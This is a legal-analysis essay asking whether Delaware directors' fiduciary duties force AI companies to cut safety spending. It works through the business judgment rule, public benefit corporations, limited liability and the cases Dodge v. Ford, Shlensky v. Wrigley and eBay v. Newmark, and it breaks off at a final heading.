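# Do Directors' Fiduciary Duties Require AI Companies to Cut Corners on Safety?

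## What directors owe shareholders, and why this might rule out safer AI

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. Trustees owe one to the people whose money they look after, and the directors of a company owe one to the company and its shareholders. Some people argue that because directors must serve shareholders, a board breaks the law if it develops AI more carefully than its rivals and earns less as a result. On this view, a company could keep its safety promises only as long as they didn't reduce its profits. Whether this follows depends on what the duties require, what judges do about a breach, and how directors behave when no judge is likely to step in.

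### Who runs a corporation

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own it. It can hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners are its shareholders, whom American lawyers also call stockholders. They put in money in exchange for shares, which entitle them to whatever is left after the company has paid its lenders, employees, suppliers, landlords and anyone else with a contract.

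Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run the business. The board supervises those officers and keeps the largest decisions for itself, such as whether to sell the company. According to Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for practising lawyers, shareholders' two fundamental rights are to elect directors and to sell their shares. Even a majority cannot give orders. In Gorman v. Salamone (2015), a Delaware court refused to let shareholders rewrite the company's by-laws so that they could hire and fire officers themselves. An investor who wants an AI model released next week can vote against the directors, sell their shares, or sue, but cannot order the company to release it.

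An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law determines its directors' duties. Most Fortune 500 companies have chosen Delaware, and courts in other states widely follow Delaware's decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a San Francisco address but is incorporated in Delaware, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed to sell shares to the public. Delaware's code contains little about how directors should behave. Judges developed the duties case by case, mostly in the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court without juries, and on appeal in the Delaware Supreme Court.

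### Care and loyalty

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate properly before deciding. A director of an AI company meets it by reading the test results before approving a release, asking questions about them, and relying only on experts the director honestly believes are competent. The duty applies to the board's process and doesn't require it to reach a particular decision. Practical Law's guide adds that directors have "no per se duty to maximize the profits of the corporation", and gives the example of tax, where Delaware judges have ruled repeatedly that a board need not minimize what the company pays.

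The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, and not for themselves or for some other purpose. Most disloyal directors are enriching themselves, but the other purpose can also be a noble one, which is why the duty can conflict with AI safety. In In re Trados (2013), a case about a board with conflicts of interest, the Court of Chancery held that loyalty requires directors to maximise the company's value over the long term for those who supply its equity capital. Directors may consider employees, customers and the public "only instrumentally to advance that end", according to the passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a law-school text. The view that directors must manage a company for its shareholders' benefit, and may serve others only as a means to that, is called shareholder primacy.

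Directors have a duty to maximise a company's value, but not its profits. Profit is what a company earns in a given period, while its value takes in everything it may earn later. The Trados court accepted that a company may reduce this year's profit by giving to charity or raising wages, because directors can justify the spending as a source of greater profit over time. The duty of loyalty also sets an aim without specifying which action best serves it. A board that pays for three more months of testing because it expects customers to trust the product more is pursuing shareholder value, even if that expectation proves wrong. Under the Trados standard, the board should not pay for that testing if it believes shareholders will end up poorer.

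Directors may also act against the wishes of most shareholders if they honestly believe that the company will gain, as the Court of Chancery noted in a 2008 case.

### What a court will punish

Delaware judges separate the standard of conduct, which is what directors should do, from the standard of review, which is the test courts apply when someone sues. According to the Trados opinion, the standard of review is more forgiving in every situation, so a director can fall short of the duty and still win the case. Judges leave this gap on purpose because they doubt their own business skill, know that failed gambles look foolish afterwards, and want directors to take risks on shareholders' behalf.

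Courts usually review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, a presumption that protects decisions made in good faith by informed directors with no conflict of interest. The judge asks only whether the decision was a rational way to pursue the company's objectives. Once the rule applies, Practical Law's guide calls a ruling for the directors "a virtual certainty". Courts apply tougher tests to some decisions. If most of the board has a personal stake in a deal, the directors must prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair. If the board is fighting off a takeover or selling the company, it must show that it acted reasonably, a test called enhanced scrutiny.

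A shareholder can overcome the business judgment rule by proving that directors acted in bad faith, which covers intending harm, consciously disregarding their duties, knowingly breaking the law, and acting for some purpose other than the company's good. A shareholder can also overcome it by proving waste, a transaction so one-sided that no rational businessperson would approve it. Waste is very hard to prove. Delaware judges have declined to find it even in allegedly excessive pay, because paying people has a business purpose.

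Directors seldom lose money for being careless. When the business judgment rule applies, only gross negligence breaches the duty of care, and Delaware lets a company add an exculpation clause to its certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) that frees directors from paying damages for such breaches. The clause does not protect directors who are disloyal or act in bad faith, and a judge may still order the board to stop what it is doing.

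Shareholders usually bring these claims as derivative suits, in which they sue on the corporation's behalf, typically against its directors. They must first ask the board to act or show why asking would be futile. Members of the public whom an AI system might injure cannot bring derivative suits, and company law gives them no say in how the board weighs the risk.

Directors have the least discretion when the company is for sale. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. This slightly overstates the constraint, because the Trados opinion allows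 that the best value within shareholders' reach "may be no transaction at all". A board that honestly thinks the company is worth more on its own can reject a bidder, but it cannot turn down the better price because it fears for public debate. The directors of an ordinary AI company would be in the same position if a rich bidder planned to drop the company's safety rules.

### The argument in premises

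With these terms in hand, the argument that company law rules out safer AI runs as follows:

1. Directors must maximise the company's value for its shareholders.
2. Some measures that would make AI safer reduce that value.
3. Courts enforce the duty to maximise value, or directors obey it without a court's prompting.
4. So directors may not adopt those measures, and in practice they will not.

The conclusion combines a legal claim ("may not") with a practical one ("will not"). The legal claim follows from the first two premises alone, whatever the courts do, while the practical claim also needs the third. Showing that courts rarely punish directors would not be enough to refute the argument, because a conscientious director may well ask the company's lawyers what the duty is and carry it out even when no lawsuit is likely. The practical claim could also be true for reasons unrelated to duty,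 since investors may replace a cautious board or a faster rival may take its customers. In those cases, changing company law would not make AI any safer.

The first premise describes ordinary corporations, such as Google's parent Alphabet, but not public benefit corporations (PBCs), such as Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company. PBCs are for-profit, but their directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit.

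Both companies voiced the worry when explaining their unusual structures. In 2023, Anthropic explained why it was creating a trust with the power to choose some of its directors. It wrote that, by default, shareholders elect and remove directors and can sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. All of these mechanisms "push directors to prioritize the financial interests of stockholders". This claim is weaker than the first premise, because only one of the mechanisms is a lawsuit and the others work through votes and pay. Anthropic also expressly declined to discuss whether the law permits directors to look after anyone besides shareholders. OpenAI had been blunter in 2019, when it announced that its primary fiduciary obligation was to the aims of the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, ahead of its investors' financial stake.

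The legal scholar Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, examined both announcements and judged the fear of profit-minded shareholders "largely overstated". Directors may spend on safety if they believe unsafe AI is bad for business, and that belief is easy to defend because accidents bring lawsuits, bad publicity and closer attention from regulators, any of which can cripple a young company. The business judgment rule makes it hard to sue directors even when they put safety ahead of returns. Startups can also ask incoming investors to promise not to sue over certain decisions, and venture capitalists rarely take founders to court, since a reputation for suing would lose them future deals.

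Some of this applies better to startups than to publicly traded companies. A venture capitalist with a reputation to protect may decide not to sue when a stranger who bought shares on the stock exchange would, and Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. Weiss also concedes that a promise not to sue would not protect directors who deliberately sacrificed shareholders' wealth for safety. So the argument keeps some force, but only against precautions that make shareholders poorer, and only if a shareholder can prove that the board knew they would.

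### Three kinds of precaution

A safety precaution pays when it raises the company's own expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Weiss imagines a startup worth $100 million that is considering a safety feature with an even chance of raising its value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. The feature adds $5 million on average, so a board loyal to shareholders has good reason to build it despite the risk of a loss.

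"Safety at shareholders' expense" means precautions that lower the company's expected value, help outsiders, and are not required by law. "Safety required by law" means precautions the company must take under a statute, regulation or binding order, whatever they cost.

A hypothetical case shows how the kinds differ. An AI company has a model ready for release. Three more months of testing would cost $400 million in lost business and cut the chance that the model causes a disaster from 3% to 1%. A disaster would cost people outside the company $100 billion. The cost to the company itself is less certain, so the table uses two different figures for it.

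| | Disaster costs the company $10 billion | Disaster costs the company $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | −$400 million | −$400 million |
| Company's average saving (2% of its loss) | +$200 million | +$500 million |
| Result for shareholders | −$200 million | +$100 million |
| Outsiders' average saving (2% of $100 billion) | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| Result for society, shareholders included | +$1.8 billion | +$2.1 billion |

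In the left-hand column the delay is safety at shareholders' expense. It leaves them $200 million worse off on average, although society as a whole gains $1.8 billion. In the right-hand column the same delay, with the same tests and the same effect on the risk, is safety that pays. The dividing line lies where 2% of the company's loss equals the cost of the delay, which is at $20 billion. (The table treats the $400 million as a loss to society too. That is too much if customers simply buy a similar product from a rival, and too little if they go without something that they badly needed.)

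If a statute forbade release before the tests were complete, the law would require the delay and the sum would no longer matter. Directors who knowingly break the law act in bad faith, even if doing so would be profitable. Practical Law gives the example of a director who approves a waste-removal plan knowing that it violates environmental law. The Trados opinion, too, puts shareholders' interests first only "within legal limits". A safety commitment made only by contract binds the board less tightly than a statute would, because directors may decide that the company does better to break the contract and pay damages.

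The argument's second premise is true only when safety comes at shareholders' expense. When safety is profitable, directors' duty to shareholders and the public interest both favor running the tests. Anthropic has said that it sees no conflict between public benefit and returns in most day-to-day decisions, and that it created its trust with extreme events in mind.

In practice a board has to estimate the company's loss, which depends on how juries would assess damages, how many customers would leave, and whether regulators would shut the product down. Two honest boards might look at the same evidence and estimate $10 billion and $25 billion, and under the business judgment rule a court would not choose between them. This helps a cautious board a great deal, because a judge will seldom be able to tell a delay that costs shareholders money from one that the directors reasonably expected to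 make them money. It helps much less if the directors have written down that they expect shareholders to lose money from the delay.

### Why very large harms fall on outsiders

The $100 billion in the example is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the company. Customers and employees can ask for better terms if a company exposes them to danger, but the general public can't, because it has no contract with the company. The law of damages is meant to close this gap by making companies pay for the harm they do. If a court could make the company in the example pay for the whole disaster, $110 billion in all, then the delay would save the company $2.2 billion on average and cost $400 million. Shareholders would gain $1.8 billion, exactly what society gains.

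Limited liability stops this from working for the largest harms. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors and victims cannot take their houses or savings, and the company can pay out no more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion does $110 billion of damage, its shareholders lose $10 billion and the victims go without the other $100 billion, as in the left-hand column of the table. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt the company, further harm costs the shareholders nothing, so a board that considers only their interests has no reason to spend money preventing it.

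Even a company worth trillions of dollars, as Ortutay says AI companies could be, might be unable to pay for the harms that most worry people about advanced AI. It could pay for the disaster in the example and carry on, but those harms are larger. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and a $400 million delay would cut the chance of it from 0.03% to 0.01%. The delay would save shareholders at most $200 million on average, half of what it would cost them, but it would save society $2 billion. No company could be rich enough to cover a catastrophe that threatened humanity as a whole. Companies can also avoid paying for smaller harms, when victims cannot prove which system injured them or when each has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

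Governments usually deal with dangers of this sort by regulation, which requires companies to take precautions even at shareholders' expense. A nuclear operator's board, for example, does not have to decide whether containment buildings are good for the share price. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's founders wanted a special legal structure partly because AI companies did not yet face the outside laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. When no law requires a precaution, the board has to decide whether to take it, and must consider its duties to shareholders in doing so.

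## Dodge v. Ford (1919): a court orders a dividend

People who say that directors must maximise shareholder value usually cite Dodge v. Ford Motor Company, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Two shareholders had sued because Henry Ford was holding back the company's profits, which he testified he wanted to share with workers and car buyers. The court ordered the company to pay a dividend, but it let Ford continue the expansion and price cuts that the shareholders opposed. Law professors still argue over how much of a duty the decision establishes.

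### A surplus and a price cut

John and Horace Dodge made engines for the Ford Motor Company in its early years. According to the magazine Financial History (2022), Ford could not pay for the first parts and offered each brother 5% of the company instead. Henry Ford, the president, owned 58%, and nobody could join the board without his support.

The company paid a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. According to the accounts in the court's opinion, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, it also paid $41 million between December 1911 and October 1915 in special dividends, which boards declare when they have cash to spare. The brothers' tenth of that came to about $4.1 million. In 1913 they founded their own car company and used their Ford dividends to get it going, as the law professor Stephen Bainbridge recounts in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2023).

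Then the special dividends stopped. The company made a profit of nearly $60 million in the year to July 1916 and ended the year with almost $54 million in cash and bonds. Ford announced that he would put most of the profits back into the business. He planned to double the main factory, build blast furnaces beside the River Rouge to make the company's own iron, and eventually produce a million cars a year. He also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could already sell every car it made. The court put the immediate cost of the price cut at $48 million a year or more.

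The brothers sued in November 1916, asking the court to stop the expansion and make the company pay out at least three quarters of its spare cash. They claimed that their shares were worth at least $50 million but that they could sell them only for less, because a buyer could expect only the small regular dividend.

Both sides had commercial motives. The Dodges wanted cash while they were building up a rival company, and Ford may have wanted to deny them that cash. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, thinks Ford was protecting a monopoly as well as squeezing the brothers out. The company made nearly all the popularly priced cars in the United States, and it had to spend heavily on labour and factories to keep that monopoly. Much of Ford's apparent generosity was therefore profitable. Bainbridge reports that doubling pay to $5 a day cut yearly worker turnover from over 400% to 15%, and that the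 company's share of the new car market rose from under 10% in 1909 to 42% in 1917 as prices fell.

### Ford's testimony

Ford's written defence made an ordinary business case. He argued that cutting prices and raising output every year had made the company rich, and that it was behind on its orders. The company could build about 10,000 trucks that year, but its sales department thought it could sell 100,000. He expected the blast furnaces to save nine or ten dollars on each car, and he wanted a large cash reserve in case business collapsed.

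Ford sounded different on the witness stand in 1917. *Introduction to Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Kawaguchi, 2014) reprints parts of his cross-examination by Elliot Stevenson, the Dodges' lawyer. Ford confirmed that he had told a newspaper he did not believe in making "such awful profits" on cars. Stevenson asked what the company was organized for, except profits. Ford replied that it was organized "to do as much good as we can, everywhere, for everybody concerned". He included the stockholders among the people he hoped to benefit but gave them no priority. M. Todd Henderson, the legal historian of the case, ranks this "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant".

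Ford may have talked like this to protect his company's brand. Roe argues that he would have damaged it if he had defended his plans in court as a way to keep a monopoly profit. A company that presents itself to workers and customers as a public benefactor cannot easily tell a judge that it is only after money. AI companies that advertise their concern for humanity could face the same difficulty, unless their legal form allows them to act on that concern.

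### Two rulings

The trial court gave the Dodges most of what they wanted. It ordered a dividend of about $19.3 million, banned the blast furnaces, and forbade the company to add to its fixed assets. The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend and reversed the rest.

Justice Russell Ostrander (1919), who wrote the opinion, gave practical reasons for letting the expansion go ahead. The company could raise its prices again at any time, so nobody could be certain how the larger business would turn out. Firms have to plan for a distant future and for the competition they expect. Judges "are not business experts", he wrote, and the company's record suggested that its managers were capable. He had no doubt that philanthropy had strongly influenced Ford's policy, but he was not convinced that its effect on how the business was run threatened shareholders' interests.

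Ostrander justified the dividend largely by arithmetic. He added up the planned spending on the blast furnaces, the enlarged factory, the land and other items, which totaled $24.2 million. Paying for all of it at once would still have left the company nearly $30 million, and more cash was coming in every day. He concluded that the directors should have distributed a very large sum even if the expansion was a good idea. The company had to pay the dividend on every share, so the Dodges were due about $1.9 million for their 10% stake and Ford about $11.2 million for his 58%.

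The court let the price cut stand, even though Ford would give up at least $48 million of revenue in the first year, two and a half times the dividend, and most of the benefit would go to car buyers. Ostrander listed prices, along with wages and working hours, among the matters that directors may settle in good faith. If the decision had required Ford to charge whatever earned the most money that year, the court would have struck down the price cut.

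### Whether the result depended on the famous sentence

The case is famous for a passage that comes shortly before both rulings in the opinion. Ostrander wrote that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of ...". Directors may choose the means to that end, but they may not change the end itself or hold back profits "in order to devote them to other purposes". He would allow a hospital for employees as an incidental expense, but not a general plan to benefit mankind at other people's expense.

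Later courts must follow a court's holding, which is the reasoning that supports its result, but not its dicta, which are remarks it could have left out. Lynn Stout's *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) calls the passage an offhand remark, and Rhee (2023) writes that the court "gratuitously remarked" on the purpose of a corporation. Ostrander's reasoning about the money supports them, because he assumed for the sake of argument that expanding served shareholders' best interests and still found no justification for keeping the $30 million that the expansion didn't require.

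Bainbridge answers with an argument from the Yale law professor Jonathan Macey. Courts of the time almost never ordered a dividend, and they required proof that the directors had acted in bad faith or abused their discretion. To find an abuse here, the court had to explain what was wrong with Ford's reasons, and it faulted him for meaning to run the company mainly for the benefit of people other than its shareholders. In Macey's view, Ford lost because of what he said he was doing, rather than what he did. Henderson even claims that if Ford had defended his treatment of workers as good for business, he "undoubtedly would have won".

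Ford might have lost on the dividend even if he had been a better witness. Better testimony could have helped him defend the wages, the price cut and the factories, but he won on those points anyway. To avoid paying the dividend, he needed a business reason for holding $30 million that he had no plans to spend. His lawyers had offered one, a reserve against a slump, and Ostrander answered it by pointing to the company's steady daily income. Ford's testimony must have made the reserve look like a pretext. A judge who trusted him might have deferred to him, but the sum was so large that even that judge could have ruled against him.

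The passage is best read as part of the holding, though on a narrow point. Ford had said that the company made too much money and should share it with the public, and the court held that this did not excuse the directors from paying a dividend. To reach that result, the court did not need to hold that directors must choose the most profitable option in every business decision, and the fact that it left Ford's price cut in place counts against that broader reading. An AI company that accumulated idle profits and said it was keeping them for humanity would be in Ford's position, but testing a model for three more months would be an operating decision, more like his choice of prices.

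### The Cubs' floodlights

Almost fifty years later, in Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), an Illinois appeals court considered a derivative suit by Shlensky, a minority shareholder in the company that owned the Chicago Cubs. The first major-league night game was played in 1935, and every team except the Cubs had since adopted them. According to Quimbee's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a summary for law students, Shlensky argued that the Cubs sold fewer tickets and made less money than other teams because they played only during the day. He wanted the court to make the company install floodlights.

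Philip Wrigley, the team's president and majority owner, thought of baseball as a daytime sport and believed that night games would harm the neighbourhood around the ballpark. According to Shlensky, Wrigley had admitted that he did not care whether the Cubs would gain financially. The trial judge dismissed the suit without hearing evidence, and the appeals court agreed. It held that courts should not interfere unless directors' conduct involves fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges also suggested business reasons Wrigley might have had. Fans might stay away from a ballpark in a run-down area, and the ballpark would lose value if the neighbourhood declined. They added that they were not deciding whether he was right.

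Textbooks often explain the different outcomes by Ford's candour. Ford testified that he was running the company for everybody's good, while Wrigley never testified. This is only part of the explanation. The Illinois judges were deciding whether to dismiss the suit at the outset, so they had to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims were true. Those claims included Wrigley's admission that he was indifferent to the money, but the judges still supplied him with a business motive.

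The plaintiffs had also proved very different amounts. The Dodges had been through a full trial with eighteen witnesses, and the company admitted the accounts that showed its spare cash. Shlensky had not shown that floodlights would bring in more than they would cost to install and run. He pointed to other teams' night games and asked the court to infer the rest. Nor did Wrigley have anything like Ford's conflict with the Dodges. Ford controlled the board, the brothers were competing with him, and they had no good way to sell their shares. Wrigley had no such quarrel with Shlensky, and as the majority owner he bore most of any loss himself. (Ford made the same point in his own defence, telling reporters that he could not cost the Dodges $10 without costing himself $58.)

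Perhaps the most important difference is what the plaintiffs asked for. The dividend paid out money that Ford already had and did not need. Ordering floodlights would have meant telling a business how to operate. The Dodges also asked for that kind of order when they tried to stop Ford's expansion, and they lost on that request. The Illinois judges discussed the Ford case and took this refusal to stop the expansion as a sign that the Michigan court, too, would intervene only where directors had broken faith with shareholders. If courts follow this pattern, a shareholder who wants a court to make an AI company release a model sooner has a weak case.

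### Is there a duty to maximise?

Neither case settles what directors ought to do when no court will stop them. The scholars who debate this mostly agree that shareholders rarely win such suits, but they disagree about whether a director who knowingly gives up profit for the public's sake has done anything wrong.

Stout argued that there is no duty to maximise shareholder wealth. She read Ford as a case about a controlling owner who mistreated a minority, and Ostrander did write of the duties that Ford and his fellow directors owed to "protesting, minority stockholders". Statutes don't impose a duty to maximise either. Delaware's code lets a corporation pursue "any lawful business or purposes", and most certificates of incorporation are just as broad. The business judgment rule protects boards that put something else ahead of profit. Stout and her allies also objected that the decision is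 old and comes from Michigan. It does not bind Delaware judges, who took up the question in eBay v. Newmark (2010).

Bainbridge replies that the Ford decision was good law in 1919 and still is. The legal scholar Robert Miller also argues that the law requires directors to manage the company for shareholders' benefit. Bainbridge's best evidence is how courts reasoned before the Ford case went to trial. In 1896 a New York judge allowed the piano maker Steinway to pay towards a church, a school, a library and baths for its workers because the spending made the company's land easier to sell. In 1909 another New York court let an insurer pay for hospital grounds as a way of attracting good employees. If directors had been free to spend shareholders' money on others, the judges would not have needed to look for a benefit to the company. Even Merrick Dodd, an early advocate of corporate social responsibility,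 conceded in 1932 that the Ford decision reflected the orthodox view.

Bainbridge argues that the business judgment rule limits how courts enforce the duty but leaves the duty itself in place. Directors have wide freedom over strategy, prices and pay, provided they say they aim to benefit shareholders. Macey accepts that this makes the duty nearly impossible to enforce, since a court can hardly ever disprove what directors say about their own motives. Conscientious directors may still obey the duty, even though others could satisfy a court just by choosing the right words.

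In *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005), Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge argued that directors have always had limited discretion to give up profit for the public good, and that they should have it. The law never forbids every harmful act, but people who run their own businesses are also restrained by conscience and by what their neighbours would think. Shareholders in a large company feel little of this pressure, since they seldom know what the company is doing and nobody blames them personally. If directors had to maximize shareholders' wealth, a corporation would therefore behave worse than a person running their own business. Elhauge thought that market pressure usually keeps sacrifices of profit modest, and that courts are right to be stricter when that pressure disappears, as it does when directors are about to sell the company.

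Charitable giving fits his view fairly well. In A. P. Smith v. Barlow (1953), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Role of Corporations in Society* (2024), shareholders challenged a New Jersey valve maker's $1,500 gift to Princeton University. The state's supreme court cited the Ford case for the old rule that a gift must benefit the company, but upheld the gift, reasoning that modern corporations must accept social as well as private responsibilities. The judges added that the gift would pass the old test too, because companies need educated staff and a free society to do business in. They also noted that the gift was small, and New Jersey's statute required a shareholder vote on gifts above 1% of the company's capital and surplus. The case therefore lends little support to sacrifices as large as delaying an AI model.

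The three positions lead to different advice for a board considering safety at shareholders' expense. The delay described earlier leaves shareholders $200 million worse off on average and saves outsiders $2 billion. Stout would tell the directors that they may order the delay and give the true reason. Elhauge would probably agree, if the loss is modest for a company of that size and the company is not up for sale. His argument is strongest for dangers like this one, where damages law does not make the company pay for most of the harm.

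Bainbridge would have to tell the directors to release the model if they believe the figures. If they honestly expect the delay to protect the company's reputation and earn back its cost, they may order it and give that as their reason. This approach rewards boards for being vague. Directors who carefully calculate and record the loss to shareholders face more legal risk than directors who never calculate it, even though the first group has thought harder about safety.

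Stout and Elhauge both read the law as allowing directors to be careful, not requiring it. On either view, a board that looked at the same figures and released the model immediately would not have breached any duty to its shareholders.

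## eBay v. Newmark (2010): craigslist's owners say they do not seek profit

In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery decided a dispute much like the Dodge brothers' suit against Ford. The two men who controlled craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, openly rejected running it to maximise shareholders' wealth. The only other shareholder, the auction company eBay, sued them over three measures they had taken against it. The court cancelled two of the measures and declared that the directors of a for-profit corporation must promote its value for shareholders. It did not order craigslist to charge its users more, and eBay had not asked for that.

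### A competitor buys in

Craig Newmark started craigslist in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco. It grew into the most used classifieds site in the United States, with about 34 employees in an old Victorian house. Nearly all its advertisements were free. It charged only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. William Chandler (2010), the court's chief judge, described craigslist in his opinion in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* as a for-profit business that operated largely as a community service.

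Newmark and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the shares. A third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, wanted the site to charge for more of its services. The other two resisted, so he looked for a buyer for his stake. eBay bought it in August 2004 for $32 million. Knowlton received half, and Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each. After the deal, Newmark owned 42.6% of the company, Buckmaster 29% and eBay 28.4%.

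eBay hoped to buy the rest one day, but it also insisted on the right to compete. The shareholders' agreement granted that right with conditions. If eBay opened a rival job-listing site in the United States, it would lose its veto over new shares and over harmful changes to craigslist's certificate of incorporation. In return, it could sell its shares to anyone. In June 2007 eBay launched such a site, called Kijiji. Evidence at the trial suggested that its staff had used craigslist's confidential figures to plan it. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake, and eBay's chief executive replied that she would rather buy the remainder of craigslist.

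### Three measures against eBay

Newmark and Buckmaster consulted lawyers for six months and then, on 1 January 2008, approved three measures without warning eBay.

One was a rights plan, or poison pill, which lets the other shareholders buy many new shares for almost nothing if somebody buys too many of the existing ones. craigslist's pill would take effect if eBay acquired another 0.01% of the company, or if an outsider acquired 15%. eBay could therefore neither add to its stake nor sell it in one block.

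They also staggered the board, so that shareholders would elect one director a year instead of all three at once. eBay had relied on cumulative voting, which allows a shareholder to cast all its votes for one candidate. If the company had 100 shares, each with one vote per open seat, eBay would have 85.2 votes for its candidate when three seats were open. The other two owners would have 214.8, or only 71.6 for each of three candidates, so eBay would be sure of a seat. With one seat open, eBay would have 28.4 votes against 71.6 and could not win the seat by itself.

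Finally, they offered each shareholder one new share for every five on which the shareholder gave craigslist a right of first refusal, meaning the right to match an outsider's offer. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted. eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%. Even without the staggered board, eBay would have needed a quarter of the shares to be sure of electing a director.

| Measure | Effect on eBay | Standard of review | Result |
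|---|---|---|---|
| Poison pill | Could not buy more shares or sell its stake as one block | Enhanced scrutiny | Cancelled |
| Staggered board | Could no longer choose a director by itself | Business judgment rule | Upheld |
| New shares for a right of first refusal | Stake fell from 28.4% to 24.9% | Entire fairness | Cancelled |

Newmark and Buckmaster were on both sides of the share offer, so they had to prove that it was entirely fair. They couldn't, because each already held a right of first refusal over the other's shares and would have given up little by granting another, while eBay would have had to give up its new freedom to sell to anyone.

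The staggered board brought Newmark and Buckmaster no money, and Delaware law does not entitle a minority shareholder to a board seat. Under the business judgment rule, they needed only a rational business purpose, and keeping eBay, a competitor, out of confidential board discussions was enough.

### Why the community purpose failed as a defence

To justify the poison pill, the directors had to show that they were pursuing a proper corporate purpose by reasonable means. They argued that they were protecting craigslist's culture, because after their deaths their heirs might sell to eBay, which would abandon the site's public-service mission and charge for more of its services. They relied on Paramount v. Time (1989), in which the Delaware courts had let the publisher of *Time* magazine resist a takeover partly to protect its journalistic culture.

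Chandler replied that even the Time decision did not protect culture for its own sake. He held that promoting the interests of people other than shareholders "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". He admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but thought a for-profit corporation was the wrong vehicle for "purely philanthropic ends", at least when it has other shareholders who want a return. Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen that form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, so their duties included promoting the corporation's value for its shareholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He added that nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected.

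So directors may not make serving users or the public the company's goal at an unwilling shareholder's expense. By this standard, a board breaches its duty if it orders safety measures at shareholders' expense purely to benefit outsiders.

### How far the decision reaches

Some readers took the decision as proof that companies must maximise profits. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a post on the law blog Litigation & Trial, warned that modest charity was safe but that any company acting seriously on its philanthropy would "get eBay'd". It also disputed the word "philanthropic", arguing that craigslist's frugal, community-minded culture had been a hallmark of its success.

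The warning is broader than the decision. eBay sued over measures that reduced its power and the value of its stake, not over craigslist's low prices. Chandler wrote that when the business judgment rule applies, his court will not question rational judgments that higher pay, charity or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. A dispute about prices would normally come under that rule. He also gave a business reason for free advertisements, which is that they attract the users that estate agents and employers pay to reach. If eBay had asked him to make craigslist charge more, it would probably have lost, as Shlensky did when he asked for floodlights.

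Chandler also had other reasons for cancelling the pill. He found that Newmark and Buckmaster's real motive was to punish eBay for competing, and that they had not proved that craigslist had a distinctive culture. He also found that the pill did not suit its stated purpose, because the two men could preserve the culture while they held a majority, whoever owned eBay's shares. Any one of these findings would have been enough to cancel the pill, so a lawyer could dismiss the passage about "Inc." as dicta. But Chandler wrote that the defence failed "both factually and legally", so the legal principle was one of his stated grounds. The same court repeated the principle in Trados three years later.

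The law professors Lyman Johnson and David Millon argue, in a passage reprinted in *Corporate Power is Corporate Purpose II*, that Delaware law gives founders broad freedom to choose a corporation's purpose and write it into the founding documents. The craigslist ruling is consistent with that view, because Newmark and Buckmaster pointed to no such clause. Founders can still add one. Laster (2024) confirmed this in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, writing that a certificate of incorporation can tailor directors' duties.

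For an AI company, the decision is most relevant to fights with investors. Directors who issued themselves new shares to weaken an investor pressing for faster releases would be repeating craigslist's mistake, even if they sincerely cared about safety. Ordering more tests on a model is much less like what Chandler condemned. The penalty was mild. Newmark and Buckmaster kept control and paid no damages, and Chandler refused to make them pay eBay's legal fees because they had honestly believed their measures were lawful.

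### Did honesty lose them the case?

Many lawyers conclude that craigslist's owners lost because they admitted their motive. An article in the *American University Business Law Review* (volume 2, issue 1) compares them with Henry Ford and suggests that both might have won if they had tried harder to tie their decisions to shareholders' long-term wealth.

The owners' candour about not seeking profit explains only part of the result. The court rejected the share offer because its terms were unfair to eBay, and a better account of the owners' motives would not have changed those terms. It upheld the staggered board, although the same two men had adopted it on the same day and with the same philosophy. Their attitude to profit counted against them only on the poison pill, which also had other defects.

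Buckmaster did give a business reason, testifying that the community mission was the basis of the company's success and that without it craigslist would be "an also-ran". Chandler was unconvinced because he saw no evidence that the directors had compared other strategies or asked how the pill would affect the company's value. He called the claimed culture a fiction, "invoked almost talismanically" for the trial. So stating a commercial reason may not be enough when directors have the burden of proof and a judge has watched them testify.

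Directors who openly order a delay at shareholders' expense still risk losing the protection the business judgment rule would otherwise give them. The craigslist decision supports treating such an order as a breach, though Chandler did not have to apply the principle to an ordinary operating decision. Morris James' *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), a note by a Delaware law firm, draws the more practical lesson that people who want to run a company as a hobby should be careful about whose investment they accept.

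### Strine's warning against denial

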